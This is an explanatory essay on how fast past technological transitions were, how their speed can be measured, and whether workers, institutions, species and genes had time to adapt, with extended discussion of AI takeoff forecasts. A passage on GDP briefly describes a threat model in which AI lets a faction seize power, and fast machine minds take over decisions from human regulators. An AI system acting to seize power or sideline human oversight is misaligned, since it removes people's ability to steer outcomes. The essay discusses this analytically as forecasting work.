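# Whether rapid technological transitions leave time for adaptation, and how their speed should be measured

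## The question and the transitions it is asked about

A technological transition is a change from one lasting way of living and producing to another, such as the change from foraging to farming. Adaptation covers the changes in genes, skills, generations or institutions that help those affected cope with the new conditions. People have long asked whether the transitions to farming and factories could happen faster than adaptation, and those who expect advanced AI to bring another transition now ask the same about the coming decades. Any answer needs a measure of speed, which is hard to find because speed depends on who or what is adapting. A farmer may never notice a change spread over three thousand years, but that change is fast for a species that adapts through its genes.

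Economists often use "transition" for smaller events. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, apply it to whatever follows a major innovation, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer. These smaller transitions left much better records than great ones such as the beginning of farming, so much of the evidence about adaptation comes from them.

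### The cases

The anthropology magazine Sapiens fits human history into one calendar year, using an older estimate that modern humans appeared in Africa roughly 200,000 years ago. If the species begins at midnight on January 1, farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, starts on December 10, and the Industrial Revolution falls in the early afternoon of December 31. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, gives rounder figures of about 10,000 years ago for farming and about 200 years ago for industry.

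These dates mark the beginnings of changes that took far longer than the word "revolution" suggests. The astrophysicist Piet Hut describes the coming of farming as a drift over thousands of years, in which people spent more and more of their time on plants and less on hunting and gathering. In *A Challenge for Humanity*, Hut (2018) estimates that industrialisation took several generations. The emergence of humans differs from the other transitions because nobody adopted it. It belongs with them because it brought a new way of living and producing, and because other species had to cope with the result.

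Researchers disagree about which transitions count as revolutions. In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer look for reinforcing feedback, in which each turn of a cycle strengthens the next until the change becomes abrupt or irreversible. They count four human revolutions: the use of fire, agriculture, complex states and industrialisation. The economist Robin Hanson looks instead for changes in the rate of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that nearly all innovations, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, happen within an economic era and do not change its basic growth rate. Among the changes that humans made, only farming and industry can be said with any confidence to meet his criterion.

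Advanced AI is the disputed fourth case. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy focused its AI funding on "transformative AI", which Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept confusing this with the more familiar idea of a "fourth industrial revolution", so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show how large a change he meant. On those charts, the rise after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Open Philanthropy had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, an estimate Muehlhauser himself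 called very contentious.

A rival view holds that AI is a "normal" technology. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, its proponents consider AI important, in the same class as electricity and the internet, but expect its effects to build up gradually over decades. On Hanson's test, though, an AI that resembled electricity would be one more innovation within the industrial era, so the unresolved dispute is about the size of the change as well as its speed. Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs still diverge sharply, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), partly because they depend on how well firms and workers adapt. This dependence makes it harder to work out the speed of change first and ask about adaptation afterwards.

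### Doubling time and takeoff

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so that the amount it adds keeps getting larger. Take an economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 3.5% annually, roughly the pace that Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, gives for the world economy. In the first year it adds 3.5 units. After 20 years it produces about 199 units and adds 7 a year. After 40 years it produces about 396, and after 60 about 788. It doubles every 20 years however large it has become, and those 20 years are its doubling time. For a constant growth rate *g* the formula is

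doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

and dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer (70 / 3.5 = 20).

An economy like this grows quickly, but its proportional growth rate is constant, so its sixth doubling takes as long as its first. In the long economic record, an acceleration means a fall in the doubling time, which is how Hanson distinguishes one "growth mode" from the next.

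Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from limited to very great capability or influence, but they disagree about when it starts and ends. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, starts it at a threshold often called "human-level" and ends it at a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. Baumann thinks this start is too late. Machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so by the time an AI matches people at its worst task, it will be far ahead of them at most others. "Human-level" AI would then mark the end of the transition. He proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to grow from 10% of the world economy to 90%.

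Open Philanthropy has also published a definition in terms of tasks: the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This definition measures what AI is able to do, whether or not it is deployed. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which measures takeoff in a similar way, separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly the systems improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly their effects grow in some domain). Impact also depends on deployment decisions and on bottlenecks elsewhere. One forecaster might therefore expect capabilities takeoff to take three years while another expects takeoff in economic share to take thirty, and the two need not disagree.

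### Four kinds of adaptation

An adapter's response time is how long it needs to make most of an adjustment. The adapter may be a species, a worker or a legislature, and response times among these differ by a factor of about a thousand.

**Genetic change takes many generations.** It works through differences in survival and reproduction, so its pace is limited by how quickly people have children. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates an average generation of 26.9 years. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) examines the genomes of 15,836 ancient people and identifies 479 places where selection had steadily made a genetic variant more or less common. The median selection coefficient, which measures the reproductive advantage or disadvantage per generation,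 was 0.86%. On the simplest model, a favourable variant with that advantage doubles its odds (its frequency relative to the alternatives) about every 81 generations, or some 2,200 years. One of the strongest cases, the major genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, had an advantage of 4.4% and rose from almost zero to about 20% in 4,000 years. These signals were strong enough to detect, and weaker selection works even more slowly.

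Genetic adaptation can take thousands of years. The variant that lets adults digest milk began to spread about 6,000 years ago, after the introduction of farming, and has kept becoming more common up to the present, according to *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares rates of change in human technologies with rates in animal bodies and finds that culture changes more per generation over every length of time examined.

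**Generational replacement takes decades.** A workforce can change completely without anyone changing jobs. The share of people in Britain working in farming and mining fell from more than 14% in 1920 to almost 1% in 2016. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) points out that in many occupations that declined gradually, older people retired and younger people did not join. The speed of this process depends on the length of a working life. If workers are spread evenly between the ages of 16 and 64, about one in 48 leaves each year, and replacing half of them takes 24 years.

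Computers brought a transition of this kind to the American labour market. Adão and colleagues used census data to track men's occupations after 1980, comparing those that depended heavily on information and communication technology with those that did not. Wages grew faster in the technology-heavy occupations between 1980 and 2000. Employment in them did not grow faster until after 2000, and young workers accounted for all of the gain because older workers had not moved into these occupations despite the higher pay.

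**Individual retraining takes years, when it happens.** The same researchers also studied the decades after 1900, when electricity and the assembly line transformed manufacturing. This time employment in the most exposed occupations rose quickly, within the first twenty years, and older workers moved into them about as readily as younger ones. The researchers attribute this to skill specificity, meaning how far the skills for the new work differ from the skills people already have. In a summary of their work, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) write that a craftsman could apply much of his manual ability to industrial machinery, while few workers in 1980 had anything close to a programmer's skills. Two episodes can't prove the explanation. Manufacturing demand also had other causes, including a world war, though a narrower measure based on electricity use led to similar conclusions.

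If they are right, how long a worker takes to adapt depends as much on the technology as on the worker. A few years of retraining is a fair rule of thumb for a modest change of trade. For a large one, many people may never retrain, and adaptation then has to wait for the next generation. Places on courses can also run out. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models displaced workers who enter a retraining system with limited capacity. Two economies in the model end up with the same amount of automation, but the one that adopts AI faster exceeds the system's capacity, and some of its workers give up and leave the labour force permanently. How far this result applies to real economies depends on how tight their limits on retraining are.

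**Laws and institutions take years to decades to change, and sometimes much longer.** Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorts institutions by how slowly they change. Firms and their partners reorganise their contracts and working arrangements every one to ten years. Major changes to the formal rules, such as constitutions, legal systems and property rights, take decades or centuries. Norms, customs and traditions take centuries or millennia. These are rough orders of magnitude from an economist surveying his field, and they concern deep reforms, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a parliament can pass one bill. Williamson makes a large exception for wars, occupations, coups and financial crises, which sometimes open a brief window for sweeping reform. His example of the normal pace is the European Union, which he considered still at an early stage after fifty years.

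### Speed, smoothness and time to adjust

How fast a transition is, how smooth it is, and whether those affected have time to adjust are separate questions, though people often answer one and think they have answered all three. Hut's example of someone carrying a cup of coffee across a room helps to distinguish them. The coffee stays in the cup if the time between steps is long compared with the time it takes to slosh from one side to the other, but it probably spills if the walker speeds up until the two times are close.

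The speed here is the walking pace, which one can measure without looking at the cup. Smoothness means walking without jerks or stumbles. A walker who speeds up evenly will still spill once the steps match the rhythm of the sloshing, while a slow walker who trips slightly halfway may spill nothing, because the coffee has time to settle. The result also depends on the cup, because coffee sloshes faster in a narrow cup than in a wide mug, and a pace that makes the mug spill may not make the narrow cup spill. Whether there is time to adjust therefore depends on how the pace compares with the coffee's response time, which one cannot learn by studying the walker alone.

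AI progress could also be smooth but very fast. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* assumes no sudden jumps in progress, yet gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of one lasting less than five. A takeoff that fast could be over before most workers had retrained, and long before a new generation had replaced them.

Hut claims that around the year 2000, for the first time in history, the time that technology takes to change society fell below the thirty years or so of a human generation. He supports this with only a handful of examples. Printing, trains and aeroplanes each took much more than thirty years to spread through society, whereas smartphones and social media took about a decade. But the rapid spread of a single product such as the smartphone doesn't show that whole transitions, such as the one to farming, have become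 faster. A generation is also only one of the response times that matter. A change that takes twenty years is too quick for generational replacement to keep up with, but it may still leave a worker ample time to learn a related trade.

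## How the speed of a transition can be measured

Measuring the speed of a transition requires choosing a quantity to track, the points that count as the start and end of the change, and a measure of time. Writers often leave some of these choices unstated, so two people can agree on the historical facts and still disagree about which transition was faster.

Whether a transition is visible can depend on which quantity is measured. World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, began to grow faster with both farming and industry. Farming hardly shows up in output per person, because, as Hanson (2000) points out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, new productive abilities mainly led to larger populations living near subsistence for most of history. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output was doubling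 about once a century, so someone counting journals would date the modern pace of growth much earlier than someone measuring output.

Some quantities have no unit at all. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives his formula for the growth of machine intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula helps in thinking about causes, but nobody can use it to time a transition without a numerical measure of intelligence. Most attempts at measurement use output instead.

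### Five clocks

Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by the calendar time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The categories matter to him because they affect which responses are feasible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the terms differently, calling a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would therefore call both a six-month takeoff and a three-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

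Human generations are a second clock, and the conversion is simple: divide the calendar years by 26.9, the average that Wang and colleagues estimated.

Baumann suggests counting in economic time, which adjusts for how quickly the economy is growing. One year of economic time is the growth of an average year today, so each doubling of output counts as 20 years:

economic time = 20 × log₂(output at the end / output at the start)

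Economic time measures a transition by how much the economy grows, so a transition during which the economy quadruples takes 40 years of economic time, however long it takes by the calendar. Baumann uses this measure because brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) or biological enhancement might have the whole world moving, say, 20 times faster by the time powerful AI arrives. Calendar time would then be a poor guide to how much happens during the transition, which he thinks is what matters. He concedes that the measure does not work when growth is zero or negative.

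Baumann's other proposal, political time, adjusts for social change. Ten years of political time bring ten times as much change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values as an average year does now. Baumann notes in a footnote that the arithmetic depends on how political changes add up. Ten ordinary years bring ten times the change of one if the changes follow persistent trends. But if the changes are random, so that each year's change is as likely to undo the last as to extend it, the total grows only with the square root of time. Ten ordinary years then bring about 3.2 times the change of one, and a tenfold change takes a century. He also expects that political change might lag behind a sudden rise in growth, and that an economic collapse could bring a lot of political change.

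Hanson times a transition against the era before it. He modelled world output over two million years as a sum of terms, each growing at its own constant rate:

output(*t*) = A₁ × 2^(*t*/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(*t*/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and still overtake all the others. His best fit with four terms produced the growth modes below, each dated by the year its term became the largest. For the time before humans, he added the growth of animal brains as a reference, though this isn't growth in output.

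| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
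| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | more than 6.3 |

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson observes that each switch to a faster mode of growth took much less time than the economy had needed to double under the old mode. The switch to farming took a few millennia, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. His later post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* repeats the point and projects that, if the next switch is as sharp as the last few and the speed-up as large, the economy will go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month or faster within about five years. This is a bold projection from two switches in human history and some much more speculative ones before it.

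### Farming and industrialisation on each clock

Hanson's four-term fit gives usable dates for industrialisation. An unnamed growth mode with a 58-year doubling time overtook farming in 1730, and industry overtook that mode in 1903, so the transition took 173 years. Hanson's estimate for the transition to farming is a "few millennia", which can be treated as 3,000 years.

| Clock | Farming | Industrialisation | Faster |
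|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3,000 years | 173 years | Industrialisation |
| Generations | about 112 | about 6 | Industrialisation |
| Economic time | at most 3.5 doublings (70 economic years) | about 3 doublings (60 economic years) | Too close to call |
| Political time | no figure | no figure | Unknown |
| Share of the previous doubling time | 1.3% of 230,000 years | 20% of 860 years | Farming |

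The number of doublings is each transition's duration divided by the doubling time of the new mode, which is 173 / 58 for industrialisation and 3,000 / 860 for farming. The farming figure is an upper limit, because part of the economy was still foraging and growing far more slowly. Political time is blank because nobody has an index of power and values that goes back that far. Industrialisation would have taken about 87 political years if politics between 1730 and 1903 changed on average half as fast as it does now, and 346 if it changed twice as fast, assuming steady trends in both cases.

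The ranking of farming and industrialisation by speed reverses between the top and bottom of the table. Industrialisation was about 17 times faster in calendar time, while farming was about 15 times faster relative to the era before it. In economic time they are nearly level, and farming may be ahead. Common estimates put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC, which is fewer than two doublings in 7,000 years.

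The measured speed of industrialisation depends on the dates chosen for it. Hanson had trouble interpreting the growth mode with a 58-year doubling time. He suspected that its main role was to help the model describe a slow transition, which a plain sum of terms does badly. In his preferred fit, which has three terms and a parameter for the sharpness of each switch, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years and does not overtake farming until 2020. If industrialisation ran from 1730 to 2020, it took 290 years, which is about 11 generations and a third of the doubling time under farming. Output doubled roughly nine times in that period: three times by 1903, another five as it rose 37-fold over the twentieth century, and once more since 2000. On these dates, the transition to farming was much faster than industrialisation when measured in doublings of output, though still slower in calendar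 years.

Hanson's own check gives a reason to distrust the dates in particular. When he refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the takeover moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates, and every duration in the table is an estimate of timing.

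The early data are weak too. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses error ranges for historical population of ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BC. The researchers who supplied these ranges did not say how likely the true values are to fall inside them. Hanson's output figures come from the economic historian Brad De Long. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, De Long pieced them together from recent GDP data, population estimates and crude guesses at income per head. Roodman reconstructed De Long's method and found that its formula for filling gaps in the data was based partly on figures that were themselves filled in.

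For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two population estimates, drawn mainly from genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Two estimates are weak evidence for the resulting doubling time of 230,000 years. But farming still ranks as the faster transition by Hanson's measure unless the foragers' true doubling time was below about 15,000 years, since only then would 3,000 years be more than a fifth of it. The population estimates are unlikely to be that far off. A worse problem is that foragers may not have had a steady doubling time. The geneticists whose work Hanson used said only that they could not reject exponential growth, and according to Cold Takes, growth was probably rather chaotic even after farming began.

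Roodman's own model does without separate eras. It fits the last 12,000 years with a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the equation is

growth rate = *s* × output^0.55

where *s* is a constant. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. On such a curve there is no fixed "previous doubling time" to divide by. The curve also implies a much slower industrialisation: going from a doubling time of 860 years to one of 15 would take about 2,200 years, or 2.6 of the old doublings, where Hanson finds a fraction of one. Roodman reports that output during the first century of the industrial revolution ran high compared with the model's predictions, and that it has run low since 1960. That is some evidence that industrialisation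 was an event with a beginning and an end, and more than a stretch of a smooth curve.

### Where a transition starts and ends

Comparing transitions fairly requires using the same rule to set the start and end of each. Baumann's rule for AI, which measures the time it takes to grow from 10% of the economy to 90%, can also be applied to older transitions. Over that span, the new sector goes from one-ninth the size of the rest of the economy to nine times its size, so the ratio grows 81-fold, which takes 6.3 doublings. If AI's output doubled relative to the rest of the economy every three years, the transition would last 19 years. Baumann adds that comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% would show whether the change is accelerating.

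When the rule is applied to Hanson's four terms, farming rises from 10% of output around 7400 BC to 90% around 2000 BC, and the two newest modes together make the same rise between about 1530 and 1890. Farming's transition then takes 5,500 years, which is just over 200 generations, 3.2 doublings and 2.4% of the previous doubling time. Industrialisation takes 350 years, which is 13 generations, 3.6 doublings and 41% of the previous doubling time. Both transitions last about twice as long as before, but industrialisation is still faster in years and generations, and slower in doublings and relative to the previous doubling time. The rule has a practical weakness, because nobody alive in 1530 could have identified the tenth of the economy that belonged to the new mode, and Hanson expects a new mode to exist in small quantities well before it visibly affects total growth.

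Baumann's rule measures AI that people have put to work, while Open Philanthropy's 20%-to-100% measure counts the cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Tasks count as readily automatable if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone now doing the tasks. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the effects might already be transformative.

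The report treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times (four powers of ten) the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, though anything from one to eight powers of ten seemed plausible. If effective compute grows by half a power of ten a year, crossing the four-power gap takes eight years. Allowing for AI's own help with research cut this to about five years, and averaging over many uncertain assumptions brought the median to about three.

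In 2023 the report's author also gave personal probabilities, now of historical interest, assuming that full automation arrives by 2100. The median takeoff was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The median was 5 years if takeoff instead starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research. That point comes earlier because AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The author expected the use of AI to grow more slowly than its abilities, taking about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that the systems did what people wanted.

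### The case against GDP

Many AI forecasters measure speed by economic growth. Under one common definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Open Philanthropy considered a similar measure, the number of years annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This measure would be easy to observe, but AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere delayed its effect on GDP.

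Critics of GDP also argue that people most need to know how long they will still be able to steer the outcome, and that they could lose this ability before growth picks up. Growth speeds up only after firms have designed products, built factories and displaced competitors, and it may even dip while they pay to reorganise. Seizing political power might require less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a faction seeking power might still pay for it. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market. The critics cite European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the great rise in world output came only in the nineteenth century.

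One objection to using world output is that growth sped up first in the countries doing the conquering. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was fast by ancient standards. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while the usual estimates for the world are nearer 50-fold. Someone watching Britain might therefore have had centuries of warning. But world output had also grown quickly in some earlier centuries, as societies recovered from disasters, so people at the time could easily have mistaken the new growth for another recovery.

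Another reply is that if companies can turn a new AI system into products within months, growth should respond before much better systems arrive, so GDP would give useful warning. Whether they can is an open empirical question, and the British figures don't help answer it. The critics instead propose calling a takeoff slow if it gives people what they want from slowness, such as small failures to learn from and widespread awareness of the danger. This definition is close to what matters, but it gives no duration and makes comparisons with the transitions to farming and industry nearly impossible. GDP remains a reasonable measure of when a transition reaches markets and wages, but it is risky to use it to judge how long people have left to prevent a seizure of power.

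### People whose lives do not speed up

A different objection to economic time is that it may hide the strain on people who still live at the old pace. Suppose AI cut the economy's doubling time to two years and the transition took three doublings. The transition would last 60 years in economic time, the same as the industrialisation of 1730 to 1903, but only six calendar years. The workforce had six generations to turn over during industrialisation, whereas only about an eighth of workers would retire in six years. A worker who needed four years to learn a new trade would spend most of the transition in training.

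Baumann's case for economic time assumes that things in general move faster, perhaps including enhanced or emulated minds. If they do, the objection loses much of its force. But Hanson's *IEEE Spectrum* essay describes a future in which only some minds speed up. Fast machine minds in key positions take over decisions, while slow human committees and regulators end up on the margins. In that future, economic time would suit the machines but seriously mislead the committees.

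Three doublings multiply output by eight whether they take six years or 173, and a society that much richer could support displaced workers for longer. Those workers would have less need to adapt quickly, but they would not learn any faster.

The objection is sound wherever the people adapting keep their old pace, which suggests measuring economic growth per human generation. Output grew by at most 2% per generation during the transition to farming and by about 38% during industrialisation. At today's doubling time of around 20 years, it grows to about two and a half times its starting level in a generation, so a generation now lives through more economic growth than one did during industrialisation. Total output is a crude measure of disruption, since some of the growth only reflects larger populations, but measuring it per generation at least takes account of the people who have to adapt.

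### Matching the clock to the question

Calendar time is the right measure for asking whether a legislature can pass a law, or a worker can retrain, before conditions change again, because both take years however fast the economy grows. Generations are better for genetic change and for occupations that shrink as older workers retire. Economic time is better for comparing whether farming or industry involved more growth, because it removes the difference in pace between the eras. Political time suits questions about who gains and loses power, but until someone builds an index for it, counting elections or changes of government is probably more honest than quoting a figure in political years.

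Hanson's clock is best for measuring how much warning past trends give. People form their expectations from the era they live in, and a switch that takes a small fraction of the old doubling time is over before the old trend has produced any visible change. Extrapolating that trend would give no hint of the switch. The clock doesn't show whether people had time to adapt. The switch to farming was the faster of the two transitions on this clock, yet it lasted more than a hundred generations.

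## The emergence of humans: slow from inside, fast in evolutionary time

The emergence of humans took roughly two thousand times as many generations as the switch to farming. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, a comparison of the full DNA of living apes, dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or 220,000 to 250,000 generations of 25 years. Nobody alive during that time could have noticed the transition. But it was short on the scale of animal evolution, and abrupt for some of the species that later met humans.

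### From the first hominins to modern behaviour

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the earliest had brains of about 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes, and dates them to about seven million years ago. This is earlier than the genetic date for the split, so the start of the timeline is uncertain by about a million years.

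The genus *Homo* came much later. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, a general theory of evolution, gives the usual dates of a little over two million years ago for *Homo habilis* and about 300,000 years ago for *Homo sapiens*. A jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia may push the origin of the genus back to 2.8 million years ago. Using the 300,000-year date for *Homo sapiens* moves farming in the Sapiens calendar from December 10 to December 17.

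Archaeologists can date modern human anatomy from fossils, but they disagree about when modern behaviour began. On the older view, it arrived in a "human revolution" about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, when ornaments, cave art, bone tools and long-distance trade appear close together in the European record. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a late genetic change affecting the brain caused it. McBrearty and Brooks rejected this view in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found many of the supposed novelties in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. They argued that people in Africa developed modern behaviour piece by piece, and that migrants later carried it to other regions.

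Later work has further weakened the case for a revolution but has not confirmed a steady build-up. In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Scerri and Will reviewed the African record region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods. They found no threshold at which all the innovations were present together, and no direct link between the innovations and a change in the brain.

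The African finds are hard to reconcile with a sudden worldwide change 50,000 years ago. But even that change would have taken 10,000 years, or 400 generations, so the people living through it would not have noticed it. If people instead developed modern behaviour between 300,000 and 50,000 years ago, they took about 10,000 generations.

### Brain growth on two scales

Brain size provides the longest numerical record of the transition. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a rise from 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to between 1,350 and 1,500 cm³ in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, over about three million years. Taking the lower figure, brains tripled:

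number of generations = 3,000,000 / 25 = 120,000

growth per generation = 3^(1/120,000) − 1 ≈ 0.0009%

doubling time = 3 million years × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 1.9 million years

A brain of 1,000 ml growing at that rate gains about 0.009 ml per generation, or a fifth of a drop of water. Differences between individuals were far larger. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) compiles data from 233 fossils, in which one standard deviation is about 10% of brain volume. At the long-term rate, average brain volume took 240,000 years to grow by that much.

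The same growth looks fast compared with the rest of animal evolution. Hanson estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, which means brains in the human line grew about 18 times faster. Other measures of human brain growth give similar ratios for the last three million years, and a lower ratio for the whole period since the first hominins.

| Record of human brain growth | Doubling time | Speed relative to Hanson's 34 million years |
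|---|---|---|
| Threefold rise in 3 million years | 1.9 million years | 18 times |
| Gingerich's trend through all the fossils | 1.7 million years | 20 times |
| Gingerich's trend after averaging over 100,000-year steps | 1.8 million years | 19 times |
| 350 ml to 1,499 ml in 7 million years | 3.3 million years | 10 times |

The comparison with Hanson's figure is still loose. His series tracks the largest brains of any animal, which have never belonged to the human line; elephants and whales have bigger ones. His rate for animals also covers about 550 million years, while the human rate covers three million. Short spans tend to give faster rates because ups and downs have less time to cancel out. If a quantity wanders at random, its typical measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the span, so a three-million-year record would look about 13 times faster than a 550-million-year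 one even if nothing had sped up. Much of the eighteenfold difference could therefore come from the choice of period.

Gingerich finds a similar effect within the human line. He estimates that average brain size typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-term rate. This estimate is an inference, since no set of fossils records successive generations, but it matches the median that biologists have measured in living species. Most of the shifts cancelled out, so someone who measured every skull in every generation would have seen plenty of change but no trend. If the shifts had all been upward, the growth that took 3.19 million years would have taken about 87 generations, or 2,200 years.

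Researchers disagree about how steady the growth was. Gingerich identifies two long standstills, from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, each followed by a phase of growth. Even if the whole threefold rise took place in the two growth phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate was only 0.0023% per generation. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls. They adjusted for body size and separated growth within each species from differences between species. To allow for uncertain dates and relationships, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and grew faster in later species. They conclude that this contradicts the idea of brief bursts between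 long standstills.

Gingerich measures absolute brain volume along one broad lineage, while Püschel and colleagues measure brain size relative to body size in each species. Both find that growth was fast in the recent past, and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds that it accelerated. Neither the growth nor its acceleration would have been visible within a lifetime.

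Brain volume is a rough guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cm³, slightly smaller than the *Australopithecus* brain at the start of the calculation.

### The animals that met humans

As early humans' brains grew, the species around them needed time to adapt, but the humans themselves did not, because the growth was a genetic adaptation.

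Many large animal species failed to adapt. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of the last 50,000 years or so. Of 57 species of plant-eaters weighing at least a tonne, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Few plants or small animals died out over the same period. The losses varied greatly by region.

| Region | Losses of large animals | Main period |
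|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | Moderate | Spread out, with some much earlier losses |
| Northern Eurasia | More severe | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area |
| North and South America | More severe still | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Australia and New Guinea | Nearly total | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | Total or nearly total | About 1,000 years ago |
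| New Zealand | Total or nearly total | About 600 years ago |

A common explanation for this pattern is that African animals evolved alongside hominins. They had two million years to become wary as hunters slowly became more dangerous, while animals in Australia and the Americas first met hunters who were already skilled. This fits the "overkill" hypothesis that Paul Martin developed from the 1960s onward, in which newly arrived people overhunted naive prey. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* describes two variants. In the "blitzkrieg" version, the animals disappear within centuries of human arrival, and in the "sitzkrieg" version, fire, broken-up habitats and disease add to the effect of hunting.

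Africa's milder losses could reflect earlier extinctions rather than adaptation. Sub-Saharan Africa lost its sabre-toothed cats in the Early Pleistocene, more than 700,000 years ago, and the variety of its largest plant-eaters had been declining since then. Earlier hominins may have eliminated the most vulnerable species long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. The remaining species would then have been harder to wipe out and better suited to living with people, even if they had not changed.

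Naivety also can't explain everything, because an animal that survives a hunt may learn to run from the next one. Slow breeding is harder to change. Suppose births in a large species can exceed natural deaths by at most 4% a year, and hunters kill 5% of the animals each year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year, halves in 70 years and falls to a thousandth of its size in about 700, so no generation of hunters sees a collapse. A species that breeds quickly could replace the same losses, which would help explain why so many of the species that died out were large.

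The main rival explanation is climate. At least 37 genera of large animals, about 80% of the total, had disappeared from North America by the end of the last ice age. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* reports that the declines there tracked climate change rather than human population growth. This is evidence against the simplest version of overkill, in which more people mean more hunting and fewer animals. The slow-breeding version is less affected, because a small, stable population of hunters could be enough to cause the declines.

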